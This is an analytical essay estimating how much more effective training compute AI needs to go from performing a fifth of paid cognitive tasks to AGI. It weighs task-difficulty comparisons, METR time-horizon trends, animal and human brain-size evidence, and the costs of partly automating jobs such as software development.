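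The comparison controls for model size but not for how well each model performed. AlphaStar played better than nearly all human players, whereas GPT-1 couldn't do any paid writing. A language model that wrote as well as AlphaStar played would have needed far more than 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would narrow the difference. Developers also now combine the two methods, so a model starts reinforcement learning with much relevant knowledge from text. The 4-OOM difference is most relevant to work that text hardly describes, because a model has to learn nearly all of it by trial and error.

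The reviewer argued that Davidson should treat both figures as minimums and might have to add them together. If language tasks span more than 4 OOMs of compute, and tasks that require reinforcement learning span just as much but each need another 4 OOMs, then the easiest language task and the hardest reinforcement-learning task could be more than 8 OOMs apart. The reviewer added that this matters only if people get paid for tasks at both extremes.

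This is a good argument against averaging the two numbers. But Davidson's final 5 OOMs for language already include 2 for the greater variety of real work, some of which is this kind of variety, so adding AlphaStar's 4 to get 9 would count some of the same difficulty twice. Adding the 4 to only the 3 OOMs that come from the benchmarks gives 7.

### Horizon length: how long training waits for feedback

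Bio Anchors gives another reason to expect a wide gap. Tasks differ in horizon length, which is the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to a model helped. GPT-3's horizon was one token, a word or piece of a word, which takes a person about a quarter of a second to read. Finnveden contrasts this with learning how to learn a new skill, where seeing whether a strategy works might take several days' worth of data. Three days contain about a million quarter-seconds, so each training example would take about a million times as much compute.

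If the network's size and the number of examples stay the same, the gap in OOMs is log₁₀ (longer horizon / shorter horizon).

| Horizon at the 20% milestone | Horizon for AGI | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 year | 3 × 10⁷ | 7.5 OOMs |
| 10 seconds | 1 month | 3 × 10⁵ | 5.4 OOMs |
| 10 seconds | 1 day | 9 × 10³ | 3.9 OOMs |
| 1 minute | 1 day | 1 × 10³ | 3.2 OOMs |

The *Takeoff speeds report* uses the first two rows. Davidson thinks horizons of one second and one year are too extreme, because AI at the 20% milestone will probably need a horizon longer than a second and developers will probably train AGI with one shorter than a year. He tentatively settles on 10 seconds and one month, rounds the result to 5 OOMs and says the gap is probably larger. If AGI also needs a bigger network, every figure in the table goes up.

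Davidson gives this evidence a weight of only two out of five, because he isn't sure that the concept is useful or that the two systems would have very different horizons. Finnveden was also unsure whether horizon length was a coherent quantity. A model might learn most of what it needs for a month-long project from short examples, then need only a few long ones to learn how to combine what it had learned. The project's horizon would then greatly overstate the compute needed. Davidson takes the idea more seriously if AGI needs a huge amount of compute, since long horizons would be a likely reason.

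### Time horizon: how long a task AI can complete

METR's similarly named time horizon measures what a trained model can do, regardless of the horizon length of its training. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on tasks, mostly in software, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long such people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

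Time horizons give some idea of whether longer tasks have needed proportionally more compute. METR found that they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By figures in the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take about three hours, which is about 5,400 times as long. *METR Time Horizons* calculated early in 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. The best public models had reached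 a time horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The table compares these rates with the growth of effective compute, taken as 10.7-fold a year throughout. If compute had to rise in proportion to task length, the last column would be 1.

| Evidence | Growth in task length | Growth in effective compute | OOMs of compute per OOM of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-5 (6.5 years) | 5,400× | 5 million× | 1.8 |
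| METR's trend, 2019–2025 | 3.3× a year | 10.7× a year | 2.0 |
| METR's trend, late 2026 | 10× a year | 10.7× a year | 1.0 |
| Combined benchmark scale | 4.2× | 10× | 1.6 |

Compute has therefore grown at least in proportion to task length, and considerably faster for most of the period. The last row comes from a scale that Ho and colleagues built without assuming any relation between ability and task length, so its rough agreement with the other rows gives them some support. The figure for late 2026 may be too low, because effective compute could be growing faster by then than it did up to 2025.

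None of this shows that long tasks need more compute because of their length. The extra compute also made models better at short tasks, and a model that makes fewer mistakes at each step will get further through a long task before a mistake ruins it. The measurements are also rough. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) cites a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the upper end of the uncertainty range was about 21 hours, 4.4 times as high. A revision by METR (2026) reduced that ratio to 2.3. Even so, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

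With those reservations, the rates give another estimate of the gap. Suppose AI reaches the 20% milestone with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours, and AGI must complete a year's work, about 2,000 hours, with 80% reliability. METR found in 2025 that horizons at 80% reliability were about a fifth as long as at 50%. The 50% horizon would therefore have to reach about 10,000 hours, which is 370 times longer, or 2.6 OOMs. If each OOM of task length takes 1 to 2 OOMs of compute, the gap is 2.6 to 5.1 OOMs. If people can split all larger projects into pieces of a month or less, the same calculation gives 1.5 to 3 OOMs.

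### Work that is hard to check

Those figures apply to work that resembles METR's tasks, most of which a computer can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that AI agents did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. A program can also pass every test and still be too untidy to use. In later work described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

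The November 2026 update included more tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet with the same training, the best models could by then often complete checkable tasks that take a skilled person several working days.

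The compute gap between the two depends on how far judgement lags behind, which nobody has measured on a common scale. If models could do only 16-minute tasks in some field when they could do 27-hour software tasks, that factor of 100 in task length would correspond to 2 to 4 OOMs of compute at the rates above. Adding the compute needed to reach year-long work would bring the total gap to between 4.6 and 9.1 OOMs. But better training for tasks that are hard to check could remove much of the lag with little extra compute, as reinforcement learning did for mathematics and programming.

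### Simple tasks that models still fail

AI finds some short, simple tasks hard, as well as long and subtle ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 short questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem. The paper tested 18 models on these questions without tools.

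The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each version in a family four times. On that measure, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Across 19 types of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the types that were easiest for people tended to be among the hardest for models. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models nearly always got right. The types on which models were least accurate included counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

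The sample exaggerates this contrast because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong. The strict score is also a harder standard than the one they applied to people, who answered one version of each problem once and were right 90.8% of the time. A person with that chance of success on each independent try would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. AGI has to match human professionals, who also make mistakes. Errors would keep AI out of a job if no competent person would make them, or if the usual checks didn't catch them.

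Extra thinking time barely improved performance on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision. Developers can therefore make up for some missing training on text by letting a model think longer, but they probably have to improve the training for visual tasks.

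That may not take much compute. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had a strict score of 73.9% on vision. GPT-6.2 Astra, out by late November, scored 90.2%. The failure rate fell from 26.1% to 9.8% in under three months, during which effective compute would have grown by only about a quarter of an OOM at the earlier rate. On the written work that Mertens and colleagues tested, each halving of the failure rate took 2.3 to 2.9 OOMs. At that rate, a task that tolerates one error in a thousand would need 8 to 10 OOMs more than a task that tolerates one in a hundred, compared with less than 1 OOM more at the rate of the vision scores. OpenAI may have worked on vision in particular, and a quick improvement on simple pictures may not carry over to driving or surgery. But the contrast shows that a weakness that seems to need much more compute can disappear quickly once developers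 find the right training.

### From the spread to the gap

The reviewer's spread is wider than Davidson's gap because it runs from the easiest paid task to the hardest, whereas the gap starts only after AI can do the easiest fifth. If paid tasks span 8 OOMs and the easiest fifth takes up the lowest 2, the gap is 6. But every set of tasks researchers have tested leaves out some of the hardest work, such as running a company or building a new field of science, so the measured spreads are too small.

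These comparisons support a gap of about 3 to 7 OOMs. A gap of 3 would be enough if AI mainly has to extend what it already does on checkable work to longer projects, and if new training methods improve vision and judgement as quickly as they improved mathematics. The gap could be 7 if some well-paid work is far from anything in the training text and also has to be learned by trial and error, which is the case covered by adding the benchmark and AlphaStar figures. It would reach 8 or more only if those tasks were also very long, or if judgement lagged far behind programming and still needed a lot of compute to improve. Davidson's central estimate of 5 still looks sensible, though the 2 OOMs he added for the variety of real work remain as much of a guess as they were in 2023.

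## Estimates from the brains of humans and other animals

Comparisons between brains suggest a narrower gap than the estimate of about 3 to 7 OOMs based on differences between kinds of task. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and people's abilities vary widely even though their brains are fairly similar in size. If AI resembles brains in this respect, a modest increase in compute might take it from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing nearly all of them.

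Like Bio Anchors, this approach treats the brain as a computer. But it only compares brains with one another, so it doesn't require an estimate of how many operations a brain performs. The expert reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* would not have been surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% as many connections. If so, AGI would need far less compute than Bio Anchors implies, but the gap would not necessarily change, because it is a ratio.

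### Chimpanzees and rats

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calculates how large the gap would be if the step from chimpanzee to human abilities were enough to cross it. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees and slightly more than three times as many synapses (connections between neurons). He assumes that better "software" (how the brain is organised and how it learns) is worth another factor of 3. That makes a human brain equivalent to a chimpanzee brain scaled up about tenfold.

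He converts this factor of ten into training compute in two ways:

- **Model size.** A model ten times larger performs ten times as many operations on each piece of data, and developers get the best results if they also give it ten times as much data. Training compute therefore grows with the square of model size, so the gap is a factor of 100, or 2 OOMs.
- **Lifetime learning.** Chimpanzees and humans spend about the same time learning, so an effectively ten times larger brain performs ten times as many operations while its owner grows up. The gap is then 1 OOM.

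A rat's brain has about 100 times fewer synapses than a human's, and Davidson raises this to a factor of 1,000 (3 OOMs) to allow for software. Squaring that factor gives a gap of 6 OOMs. For lifetime learning, he instead adds 1.5 OOMs to the 3 because humans have a much longer childhood than rats, for a total of 4.5. He gives a range of 4 to 6 OOMs.

No animal can do a fifth of human cognitive work, so the results depend on how large a brain would need to be to reach this 20% milestone if evolution had shaped it for the purpose. Davidson finds it conceivable that a rat-sized brain would be enough, but more plausible that a chimpanzee-sized one would. The reviewer thinks any answer is basically a guess.

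Monkeys fall in between. The reviewer lists 0.5 to 3 billion neurons for a monkey's cortex and 16.3 billion for a human's. Multiplying the ratio of human to monkey neurons by Davidson's factor of 3 for software, then applying the square rule, gives a gap of 2.4 to 4 OOMs. Davidson's best guess from the animal evidence as a whole is 3 OOMs, and he gives it a weight of two out of five.

The factor of 3 for software is also uncertain. *New report*, an outline of Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, attributes most of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus*, an early relative, to better software. If better software has contributed a factor of 10 since humans and chimpanzees separated, the human brain is equivalent to a chimpanzee brain 30 times the size, and the square rule gives a gap of 3 OOMs.

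Humans also benefit from knowledge that earlier generations passed on. An AI model can learn much of this knowledge from its training text, so a model equivalent to a chimpanzee's brain might do far more paid work than a chimpanzee could. A smaller model would then reach the 20% milestone, which would widen the gap between that milestone and AGI.

### From brain size to IQ

Davidson also compares people with one another. After a few hours with the research, he concluded that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. (The average IQ is 100, and the standard deviation, or SD, is 15.) He assumes that a brain's operations per second grow in proportion to its volume, and that making an AI model 10% larger helps as much as making a brain 10% larger. The calculation has four steps:

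1. A tenfold increase in size equals about 24 successive increases of 10%, because ln 10 / ln 1.1 = 24.2.
2. At 4.5 points each, these add 109 points, which Davidson rounds to 110.
3. That is enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. He thinks this would cross the gap, from less than 20% of cognitive tasks to nearly all of them.
4. A model ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute to train, so the gap is 2 OOMs.

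With other inputs, the formula is

gap in OOMs = k × IQ range / (24.2 × IQ points per 10%),

where k is 2 if training compute grows with the square of model size and 1 if it grows in proportion to it. In Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson uses 5 points per 10%, which makes about 120 points for a tenfold increase. He describes this as "extrapolating heroically".

People with larger brains don't get more experience to learn from, so a brain ten times larger would use only ten times as much compute to learn. That makes k equal to 1 and reduces the gap from 2 OOMs to 1. The IQ range could also be narrowed to 70 to 125, which is half as many points and alone would reduce the gap from 2 OOMs to 1. Both changes together reduce it to 0.5 OOMs.

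Davidson puts the result of the IQ calculation at about 1 OOM. He then raises his best guess to 2 or 3 OOMs because AI is much better at some tasks than others, and he gives this evidence a weight of three out of five.

Even over 2 OOMs, a gain of 110 points (7.3 SDs) implies very fast progress. The rate is 3.7 SDs per OOM, about three times Greenblatt's estimate for AI.

### What brain scans have found

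People with larger brains tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but the link has looked weaker as studies have grown. The first study to use magnetic resonance imaging, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 college students. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. It then repeated the analysis with many different choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. Three-quarters of the reasonable choices gave 0.26 or less, and the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. Selective reporting seems to have inflated the results somewhat.

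To turn a correlation into IQ points, a forecaster needs to know how much brain size varies. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, give a mean volume of 1,168 cm³ and an SD of 111 cm³ for more than 20,000 British adults. A tenth of the mean is therefore 1.05 SDs, and for a correlation r,

IQ points per 10% more volume = 15 × 1.05 × r, or about 15.8r.

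Their own correlation of 0.276 comes to 4.4 points, very close to Davidson's figure.

*Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) gives a more direct estimate, based on 13,608 people from the same British health project and controlling for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry. Each additional 100 cm³ of grey and white matter was associated with a score 0.17 SDs higher. Ten per cent of the average brain is 117 cm³, which corresponds to 0.20 SDs, or 3 IQ points.

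That may be slightly low, because the test lasted only two minutes and the scores were noisy. Correcting for the noise would raise 3 points to nearly 4. The figures converted from correlations may also be low, because the SD of 111 cm³ covers men and women together. Brain size varies less within each sex, and using the within-sex SD would raise those figures by about a fifth.

### Whether size is the cause

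Davidson's calculation depends on how many points a larger brain would itself add. If good childhood nutrition, for example, both enlarges the brain and improves test scores in other ways, brain size doesn't cause all of the 4.5 points. Comparing siblings removes many such influences, since siblings grow up in the same home and have the same ancestry.

Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues, in *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, found no such link. But Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, point out that the earlier negative studies had fewer than 100 participants. In a sample of 1,022 people, they found a within-family correlation of 0.18 between brain volume and intelligence. In a second sample, of 2,698 people, the correlation with head circumference was 0.19.

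Genetic studies also test whether larger brains raise intelligence. If they do, gene variants that enlarge the brain should usually raise IQ too, though a variant can also raise IQ without changing brain size. Lee and Morris (2025) describe results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction, but only 151 of the 243 variants most strongly linked to IQ affected brain volume in the same direction. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, another genetic study, found that genes for a larger head in infancy are also associated with better test scores.

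Lee and Morris conclude that the link is "probably causal", though the pattern weakens in larger studies. They suggest that volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in critical regions.

The table shows how the different estimates would change the gap, for an IQ range of 45 to 155.

| Evidence | Correlation | IQ points per 10% | Gap if compute grows with size squared | Gap if compute grows with size |
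|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschnig and colleagues, lowest | 0.10 | 1.6 | 5.8 OOMs | 2.9 OOMs |
| Lee and colleagues, within families | 0.18 | 2.8 | 3.2 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs |
| Nave and colleagues, direct estimate | 0.18 | 3.0 | 3.0 OOMs | 1.5 OOMs |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, main result | 0.24 | 3.8 | 2.4 OOMs | 1.2 OOMs |
| Cox and colleagues | 0.28 | 4.4 | 2.1 OOMs | 1.0 OOM |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, highest | 0.37 | 5.8 | 1.6 OOMs | 0.8 OOMs |

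The two studies that best exclude other causes both give about 3 points, so 3 is a better input than 4.5. At that rate, a model ten times larger would gain about 72 points. Gaining 110 points would take a model 33 times larger and about 1,100 times as much training compute, so the gap is 3 OOMs. Using the narrower IQ range of 70 to 125 halves the gap to 1.5 OOMs.

Volume may also be a poor measure of a brain's computing power. Davidson cites a study of 94 people in which 10% more volume was associated with only 7.7% more neurons. If computing power depends on the number of neurons, 10% more computing power requires about 13% more volume, which raises his 4.5 points to 5.8. He left this adjustment out to be cautious. The same adjustment raises the lower input from 3 points to 3.9 and reduces the gap to 2.3 OOMs.

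Comparing the sexes gives a reason to be wary of relying on brain volume at all. Cox and colleagues cite a finding that men's brains are larger on average by about 1.41 SDs, or more than 10%. At 4.5 points per 10%, men would score about 5 points higher on average, but studies find little or no difference. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, other aspects of the brain's structure, function and connectivity probably compensate for size.

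### Beyond the range of human brains

The IQ calculation extrapolates a small effect far beyond the data. Almost everyone in the British sample had a brain within 3 SDs of the mean, or between about 835 and 1,500 cm³, which is only a 1.8-fold range. A tenfold increase is about four times as wide on a logarithmic scale. Even within the human range, Nave and colleagues found that the link seemed weaker or absent at the extremes.

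If each 10% increase in brain size adds 4.5 IQ points, the difference in size between the smallest and largest of these brains accounts for only about 28 points. Most of the difference between someone with an IQ of 45 and someone with an IQ of 155 must therefore have other causes. Very low IQs often result from genetic disorders or brain injuries, and there's no obvious reason to expect an AI model trained with less compute to resemble an injured brain. Ability can differ greatly between people with brains of similar size, but this variation doesn't show how much additional compute would increase ability.

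IQ scores also rank people rather than measure ability in fixed units, so a score of 155 means only that about one person in 8,000 scores higher. By Davidson's rule, a chimpanzee with effectively a tenth of a human brain would have an IQ of about −10, which has no clear meaning. Gaining a point at the top of the scale could take much more or much less compute than gaining one in the middle.

In an earlier analysis, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Bigger Brains Don't Mean Higher IQ*, Pietschnig and others warn against applying the link between brain volume and IQ to differences between species. They found that brain size is not a reliable stand-in even for differences in intelligence between people.

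### Whether larger brains learn from more data

All these estimates depend on whether training compute grows with model size or with its square. The square rule fits brains only if larger ones also learn from more experience. The reviewer found surprisingly good evidence of this across species, using the age at which infants reach a stage of object permanence, when they start looking for things they have seen someone hide.

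| Species | Neurons in the cortex | Age at this stage | Weeks per billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 250 million | 2 weeks | 8 |
| Dog | 500 million | 2 weeks | 4 |
| Monkey | 0.5–3 billion | 1–2 months | 6 |
| Non-human great ape | 7.5–9 billion | 5 months | 2.5 |
| Human | 16.3 billion | 8 months | 2 |

The ratio of learning time to neurons falls fourfold from cats to humans, though the reviewer describes it as close to a constant two weeks per billion neurons. Humans have 65 times as many cortical neurons as cats and take about 17 times as long to reach the same milestone in infancy, so learning time grows roughly with the 0.7 power of the number of neurons. If training data grew at that rate, compute would grow with the 1.7 power of model size, and the chimpanzee comparison would give 1.7 OOMs instead of 2. One milestone is a crude measure of how much an animal learns, but it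 supports something close to the square rule.

The reviewer knew of no such evidence within a species, and concluded that the gap from human IQ should be half as large. At 3 IQ points per 10% increase in brain size, that gap would be 1.5 OOMs. But this assumes that a much larger model could keep improving on the same amount of data. A brain 10% larger may get more out of an ordinary childhood, but a model 33 times larger would probably run short of things to learn, which is why developers increase model size and data together. The result is therefore between 1.5 and 3 OOMs, if the 3-point rule holds over such a large range.

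### Two kinds of difficulty

IQ and brain size place minds on a single scale from less able to more able, and AI does not fit on that scale. Davidson gives the example of a calculator, which can multiply seven-digit numbers that someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply in their head.

The reviewer used the same point to challenge the chimpanzee comparison. Primate brains share a similar design, so if one grew larger, it would probably overtake humans at nearly everything within about a doubling of size. AI has a different design and will probably become useful in many fields before it overtakes people in all of them.

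To show what this means for the gap, the reviewer imagined a chart whose horizontal axis is the lowest IQ at which a person could do a task, and whose vertical axis is how much harder the task is for machines than for people. Automation has to move from the bottom left, where tasks are easy for both, to the top right, where they are hard for both. Human IQ is evidence only about the horizontal part of that distance.

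The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that the two kinds of difficulty add up.

| Task | OOMs for the ability people need | OOMs for extra difficulty for machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying figures into a form | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking a long calculation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Noticing what is out of place in a kitchen | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Negotiating a merger | 2 | 4 | 6 |

If the easiest fifth of paid work resembles copying figures and the hardest resembles negotiating a merger, the gap is 6 OOMs. The IQ calculation would account for only 2 of them. The reviewer therefore considers IQ a reasonable way to set a lower bound on the gap, but possibly a very loose one.

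Even this lower bound depends on some paid work being hard for both people and machines. If the tasks hardest for people were always the easiest for machines, the gap could be narrower than the IQ calculation suggests. Kelly and colleagues found a pattern like this in their short questions, though their method of selecting questions exaggerated it. Running a company or building a new field of science seems hard for both people and machines, so the lower bound probably holds.

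Davidson uses the brain evidence for more than a lower bound, writing in his summary that gaps much higher than about 5 OOMs are in tension with how IQ varies with brain size in humans and chimpanzees. But a lower bound of 1.5 to 3 OOMs is compatible with a gap of 6 or 7. Brains would be evidence against such a wide gap only if AI's weaknesses didn't matter much. The reviewer accepts that this is possible. People can't outrun a cheetah, but their ingenuity more than makes up for it, and AI might likewise become so capable in some fields that it finds ways around its weaknesses in others.

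## Obstacles to automating part of a job

The gap also depends on how employers organise work. AI may be able to do many parts of a job long before anyone benefits from automating them. If so, AI will already be close to AGI when it reaches the 20% milestone, and the gap will be narrower than the differences in difficulty between tasks suggest. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives this argument a weight of four out of five, the same as the comparisons between kinds of task, but he doesn't quantify its effect on the gap.

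### Why AI might take on little until it can do nearly everything

Davidson's example is giving a presentation. Someone has to learn about the topic, plan the talk, write it, check it for errors and deliver it. Each step has smaller parts, such as finding relevant articles and extracting what matters from them. His argument goes as follows:

1. Before AGI, AI mostly takes over some parts of a job and leaves people to do the rest.
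2. Dividing the work has a cost, because somebody must prepare inputs the AI can use and fit its output into the next step.
3. That cost may exceed the savings until AI can do nearly all the parts.
4. Most jobs require similar abilities, so AI reaches that point in most of them at about the same time.
5. AI can therefore readily perform little paid work until shortly before it can do almost all of it.

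Dividing a job between a person and a machine requires handovers between them. This raises the compute needed for the 20% milestone more than the compute needed for AGI, which can take over the whole job. The one-year limit in the definition of "readily perform" strengthens the effect by giving employers little time to reorganise. With decades to do so, they could divide up far more jobs, but even a wide gap takes less than 20 years to cross in Davidson's simulations.

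Step 4 is the weakest. AI's abilities are very uneven across kinds of work, which is Davidson's own reason for expecting a wide gap. If the tasks that are easy for AI are concentrated in certain jobs, AI can take over those jobs completely and reach 20% without anyone dividing up the others. Employers can also redesign a job to remove the parts that are hard for AI, as Davidson acknowledges in a footnote.

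### A model with 100 basic tasks

Davidson illustrates the argument with an imaginary economy that has 100 basic tasks. Each job needs 90 of them, and AI cannot take over any part of a job until it can do 80 of those 90. AI learns the tasks one by one in random order. When it can do n of the 100, it can do 0.9n of an average job's tasks, so the average job reaches the threshold when n = 80 / 0.9, or about 89.

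Jobs vary slightly because each leaves out a different ten tasks. Counting the possible combinations gives the share of jobs that AI can at least partly automate.

| Basic tasks AI can do | Jobs past the threshold |
|---|---|
| 85 | 0.6% |
| 86 | 3% |
| 87 | 12% |
| 88 | 34% |
| 89 | 71% |
| 90 | 100% |

AI that has learned 85 of the 100 basic tasks is still almost useless to employers, but after it learns five more, employers can use it in every job. It passes the 20% milestone with the 88th task, when only 12 remain before AGI. If each task counted as soon as AI could do it, AI would pass the milestone with the 20th task, when 80 remained.

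The table shows how the gap changes with the threshold, assuming that automating those 80 tasks would take 5 OOMs of effective compute and that each task takes an equal share. The 5 OOM figure is the best guess from comparing kinds of task.

| Tasks AI must be able to do, out of a job's 90 | Basic tasks AI can do at the 20% milestone | Tasks left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 20 | 80 | 5.0 OOMs |
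| 45 | 49 | 51 | 3.2 OOMs |
| 60 | 66 | 34 | 2.1 OOMs |
| 70 | 77 | 23 | 1.4 OOMs |
| 80 | 88 | 12 | 0.8 OOMs |
| 85 | 94 | 6 | 0.4 OOMs |

Davidson chose 80 for illustration, and nothing in the model favors it over 45. Two other assumptions make the gap narrow. The first is that any two jobs share at least 80 tasks, so they all pass the threshold at almost the same time. If each job needed only 10 of the 100 tasks, and AI had to do nine of them, AI would reach 20% with 25 tasks left, for a gap of 1.6 OOMs. The second is that the calculation spreads compute evenly over the tasks. If the last 12 were much harder and took 3 of the 5 OOMs, the gap would be 3 OOMs even with Davidson's threshold.

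### What happened when AI took over part of software development

Davidson cites a 2018 study by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock as evidence that dividing up jobs is difficult. The study found that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but all the tasks in very few, and that employers usually had to redesign jobs to benefit. It predates language models that can follow written instructions. Software development now provides much better evidence, because AI has taken over a large part of the work while people still do the rest.

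He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to the code. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Because other things at the company also changed, the study attributes only part of this rise to developers' own use of AI, with a main estimate of a 46% increase.

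This is hard to reconcile with a threshold near 80 out of 90. AI was writing most of the code while people still decided what to build and reviewed 68% of the changes. The company also made the switch in ten months, just within the year that Davidson's definition allows. But it had advantages that most employers lack, including unlimited budgets for AI tools. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase was too small to distinguish from zero.

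*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that much of the gain disappears before the software reaches users. The study tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, and compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools at each stage of production.

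| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human bottlenecks. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with further effort, and the pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work at the next stage. If a 1% increase in code raises the next stage's output by θ%, and human effort stays fixed, even unlimited code can multiply that output by at most

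(1 − θ)^(−1/3).

For θ = 0.5, the limit is 1.26. Making code free would raise the next stage's output by just 26%.

AI may be able to do a large share of developers' work even if releases rise only slightly. If writing code accounts for 40% of what developers earn and AI can readily do all of it, that 40% counts in full towards Davidson's measure, however much releases rise. The bottleneck matters for the milestone only if it makes automating the work unprofitable. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on the main AI tool reached $856 per developer a month, which is little compared with a developer's salary, so a modest gain could easily cover it. The value of that gain is less certain, because Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined but no increase in total use of new apps in any of them.

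### What happens to the human part of the job

In software, AI has spread from the easy parts of the job to reviewing, so people have not remained a fixed bottleneck there. At the company with the doubling target, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The share of changes that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

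Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that the growing volume of pull requests may lead developers to use AI for reviewing. In the paper's survey, 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments autonomously. Automating one part of a job can thus make it more worthwhile to automate the next, contrary to the bundling argument.

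Some of this may be neglect rather than automation, since a team can stop checking its code without AI having learned to check it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of the merged pull requests people had written with AI received no outside review or comments. The study found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is somewhat reassuring, but serious faults can take longer to appear.

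### Agents that accept work in its usual form

Newer agents don't need the kind of specially formatted plan that Davidson's presentation-writing AI needed. A developer can assign GitHub's coding agent an issue, the written description of a problem or feature, just as they would assign it to a colleague. The agent finds the relevant code, makes changes, runs tests and submits a pull request for review, so the developer doesn't have to copy the result back into the project.

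Such agents also take on more stages of the work. In the GitHub data, autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised releases by 10%, while agents that work alongside the developer raised them by 20%. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, a tool used at a later stage has more effect because its gains pass through fewer human steps.

Software suits these agents unusually well because teams already describe tasks in writing, record every change and hand work over at a standard point. A consultancy that keeps its plans in scattered notes does none of this, so an agent would have to find and piece together the context itself. The weak results in older code suggest this is difficult even in software. The obstacle is therefore probably small for well-documented digital work and still large for much of the rest. It should shrink further as agents get better at working with disorganised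 information.

### Whether a delay is the same as a smaller gap

The expert reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected to treating slow adoption as if it narrowed the gap. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 and, after effective compute grows by another 4 orders of magnitude, all of them in 2036. If businesses take four years to adopt the weaker AI but adopt AGI immediately, the economic change lasts only from 2034 to 2036. Developers still needed those 4 orders of magnitude to get to AGI, even though the short transition makes the gap look narrow.

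The reviewer's main concern was that delays in putting AI to use can affect progress very differently from a smaller gap. For example, AI might improve its own software faster and faster, but developers have to put each improvement to use before it can speed up the next. If that always takes at least three months, they can complete no more than four rounds a year, however capable the AI becomes. A smaller gap imposes no such limit. The reviewer wanted Davidson either to model the delays directly or to explain why they would shrink towards zero as AI approached AGI.

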